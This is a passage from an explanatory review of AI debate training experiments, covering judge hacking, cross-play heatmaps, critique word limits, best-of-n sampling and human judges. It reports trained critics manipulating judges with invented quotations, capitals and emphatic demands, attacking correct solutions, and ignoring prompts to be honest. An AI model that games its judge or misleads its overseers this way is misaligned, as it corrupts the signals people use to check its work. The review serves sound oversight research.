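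Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over easily to other problems. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the solver trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the solver trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

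### The cross-play heatmap

When rewards are flat, the solver and the critic may both be improving or may both have stopped. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues took checkpoints from a debate run and matched each one with opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later. They plotted the solver's win rates as a heatmap, with a column for each solver checkpoint and a row for each critic checkpoint.

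The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of training, since its win rate rose along a row, where the critic stays the same. The critic improved for roughly the first 25%, when the solver's win rate decreased down a column, where the solver stays the same. Neither side showed consistent gains after the 40% mark, which is also about when the solver's accuracy on held-out problems levelled off.

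The early gains alone could have come from cycling, but the solver's accuracy rose at the same time, so at least part of its improvement was real. A slow cycle later in training should have kept producing gains against neighbouring opponents, but the heatmap shows no clear sign of them. Kenton and colleagues also see no clear cycling.

The test could miss a cycle that took much less than 5% of training, because the cycle could fall between checkpoints. The heatmap also leaves out matches between distant checkpoints, which the GPT-Red researchers included, so it can't show whether the final solver would lose to a much earlier critic.

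Kenton and colleagues also don't report training a new critic against the frozen final solver, so the solver may have weaknesses that the original critic never found.

### Keeping the critic in check

The game was stable partly because Kenton and colleagues restricted it. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value they used without a critic, so that neither side changed too fast for the other to keep up with. They also limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The critic's private reasoning had no such limit.

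In preliminary runs without the word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. In a separate post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They also point out that the critic has an advantage because it moves second and can tailor its attack to the solution, whereas the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

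Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Word limits are one such restriction, but some subtle errors may take more than 150 words to explain, and longer limits brought back some judge hacking. With 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy held steady.

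Prompting the critic to be honest did not work. A critic told to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution. The reward also overrode the solver's prompt. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

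Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. They would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They report that the trained critic fell short of this ideal. It pointed out some real mistakes, but it also wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge rule against the solution.

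Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak, though it had made no difference in early tests with the full-strength judge. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge's reliability then fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critic, and slowest when the solver could also reply. A solver that could reply became nearly as accurate with the weak judge as one trained with a critic and the full-strength judge.

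The extra turns helped even though their content was poor. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used capitals in its reply and accused the critic in turn.

### Better answers from a judge that is often wrong

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's answers improved while the judge became less accurate. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. The two judges were a weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a copy of the original Qwen model.

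With the weaker judge, the solver's accuracy rose to between that of a solver without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with four turns, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The stronger judge also came to accept spurious objections, but more gradually.

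A solver can improve under a bad judge because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, in this case on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. The table compares three hypothetical judges when 75% of answers are right.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Advantage of being right | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
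| Before hacking | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 80% | 0.43 |
| Hacked by the critic | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 46% | 0.25 |
| Hacked by the solver | 98% | 97% | 1 point | 74% | 0.03 |

The second judge is wrong more than half the time but still gives the solver a strong incentive to answer correctly. The third is right 74% of the time, but only because it accepts almost every answer and most answers are correct. It gives the solver almost no incentive to improve.

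The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to measure the judge for this reason. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

```
MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and FN is the number of right answers it rejects, while FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects.

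One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments fits this account. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge became less reliable, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as usual. But if the critic wins every debate, correct answers no longer have an advantage, which may be why accuracy collapsed when critiques had no word limit.

### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues think task difficulty explains much of the difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions easily, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which both the solver and the critic still had much to learn. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find, so inventing mistakes may be its easiest way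 to win.

The training methods also differed, and Kenton and colleagues used more capable models. The Llama judge was probably easier to sway because it was small, but the stronger Qwen judge showed the same trend. A weak judge may therefore have sped up the hacking without being its only cause.

Speaking order alone can't explain the difference. The critic spoke last in all of Wells and colleagues' debates, which they consider an important flaw, but the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main runs, where the judge remained reliable. The runs with the weakened judge, however, suggest that letting the solver speak last can help.

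The best-supported explanation is the limit on critique length. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times as much as DeepMind's, and removing the limit at DeepMind also produced a critic that dominated the game. But the two failures differed, since answers kept improving in one experiment and collapsed in the other. Wells and colleagues also ran only one random seed per setting, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

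### Best-of-N sampling instead of training

Training both players is expensive and makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a result. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment approximated self-play by choosing among ready-made arguments. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model judged every pair. "Best-of-n" means drawing n of the solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If the N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and draws can repeat, then

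```
P(the solution ranked r is chosen) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n
```

With N = 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. Increasing n therefore has an effect like more training, but doesn't change the model.

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because a critique succeeds when the judge gives the solution a low score. The procedure first calculates each solution's expected score against the critic's choices, then applies best-of-n to the solutions using those averages. Researchers can increase the selection pressure on one player without changing it for the other.

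The experiments used 28 questions from three benchmarks. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic that was prompted but not optimised prevented this, and optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference. On visual puzzles, choosing by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped on both of these benchmarks but hurt on formal mathematics, where giving the solver more reasoning tokens worked better than debate.

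These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary tests, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that a solver trained with reinforcement learning can discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, which best-of-n can't do. Over many steps, the solver may learn to beat a critic that never changes.

The sampling method also makes small benefits from a better critic hard to detect, because as n grows, the results depend on fewer critiques and become noisier. To save money, the researchers gave the debaters no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Because both sides choose from fixed lists, the method can't show whether play would settle or cycle in training.

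### A small test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, which aims to stop a dishonest debater from winning with hidden flaws. Their prover and estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has only one billion parameters. The prover broke claims about a story into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and larger models checked the last subclaim.

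Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Longer runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar problems. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave estimates near 50% for almost everything.

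Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. They conclude that even when an equilibrium has good incentives, training may be unable to find it. That may be true, but the prover hardly changed, so the experiment can't show where successful training would lead. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations in the main run. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

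The experiment also departed from the theory by training the estimator to match the checkers' verdicts instead of to compete with the prover for reward. The debates were too shallow for complicated hidden flaws, and Guan and Hou did not measure whether such flaws helped the prover. The experiment showed that very small models struggle to play the game, but it didn't test whether the game's equilibrium is honest.

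### When a critic helps an AI judge

A critic is useful only if it has information that the judge lacks but can use. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training any models. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged the answer. For comparison, the same judge also read a case made by the proposer alone.

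The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
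| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but was still statistically significant.

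In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique. The study can't show which of these two differences matters more, because it covered only five pairings and the differences appeared together.

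Further rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts, which matches Arnesen and colleagues' result. Rebuttals may still matter in training, as DeepMind's experiment with the weakened judge suggests. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were not rewarded for winning and could agree with a correct answer. A critic rewarded for defeating the solver has a much stronger incentive to mislead the judge.

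Even a knowledgeable critic may struggle to convince the judge. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. The judge's task was also difficult because it had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a flaw in one step did not prove the answer wrong.

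### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges and a range of AI judges. Each judge first chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, and the judge chose again.

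| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In a separate group of people who heard from a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is consistent with no effect.

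People and AI judges are difficult to compare because they started from different levels. Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, whereas the AI judges in the table already knew most of the answers, so their scores had further to fall. The human result is also modest, since people ended at 57.6% and guessing would have scored 50%. With roughly 100 people per condition, the standard error of that final score is about 5 points.

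Several independent judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. Among AI judges, larger panels did not significantly improve accuracy. When all the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, discussion tended to pull them towards the majority view, even when that view was wrong.

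A panel of judges may help because its members make different mistakes, but debate training would reward arguments that fool most of them. Carro and colleagues' debaters had not trained against their judges, so the study doesn't show how well people would resist debaters trained on thousands of human verdicts.
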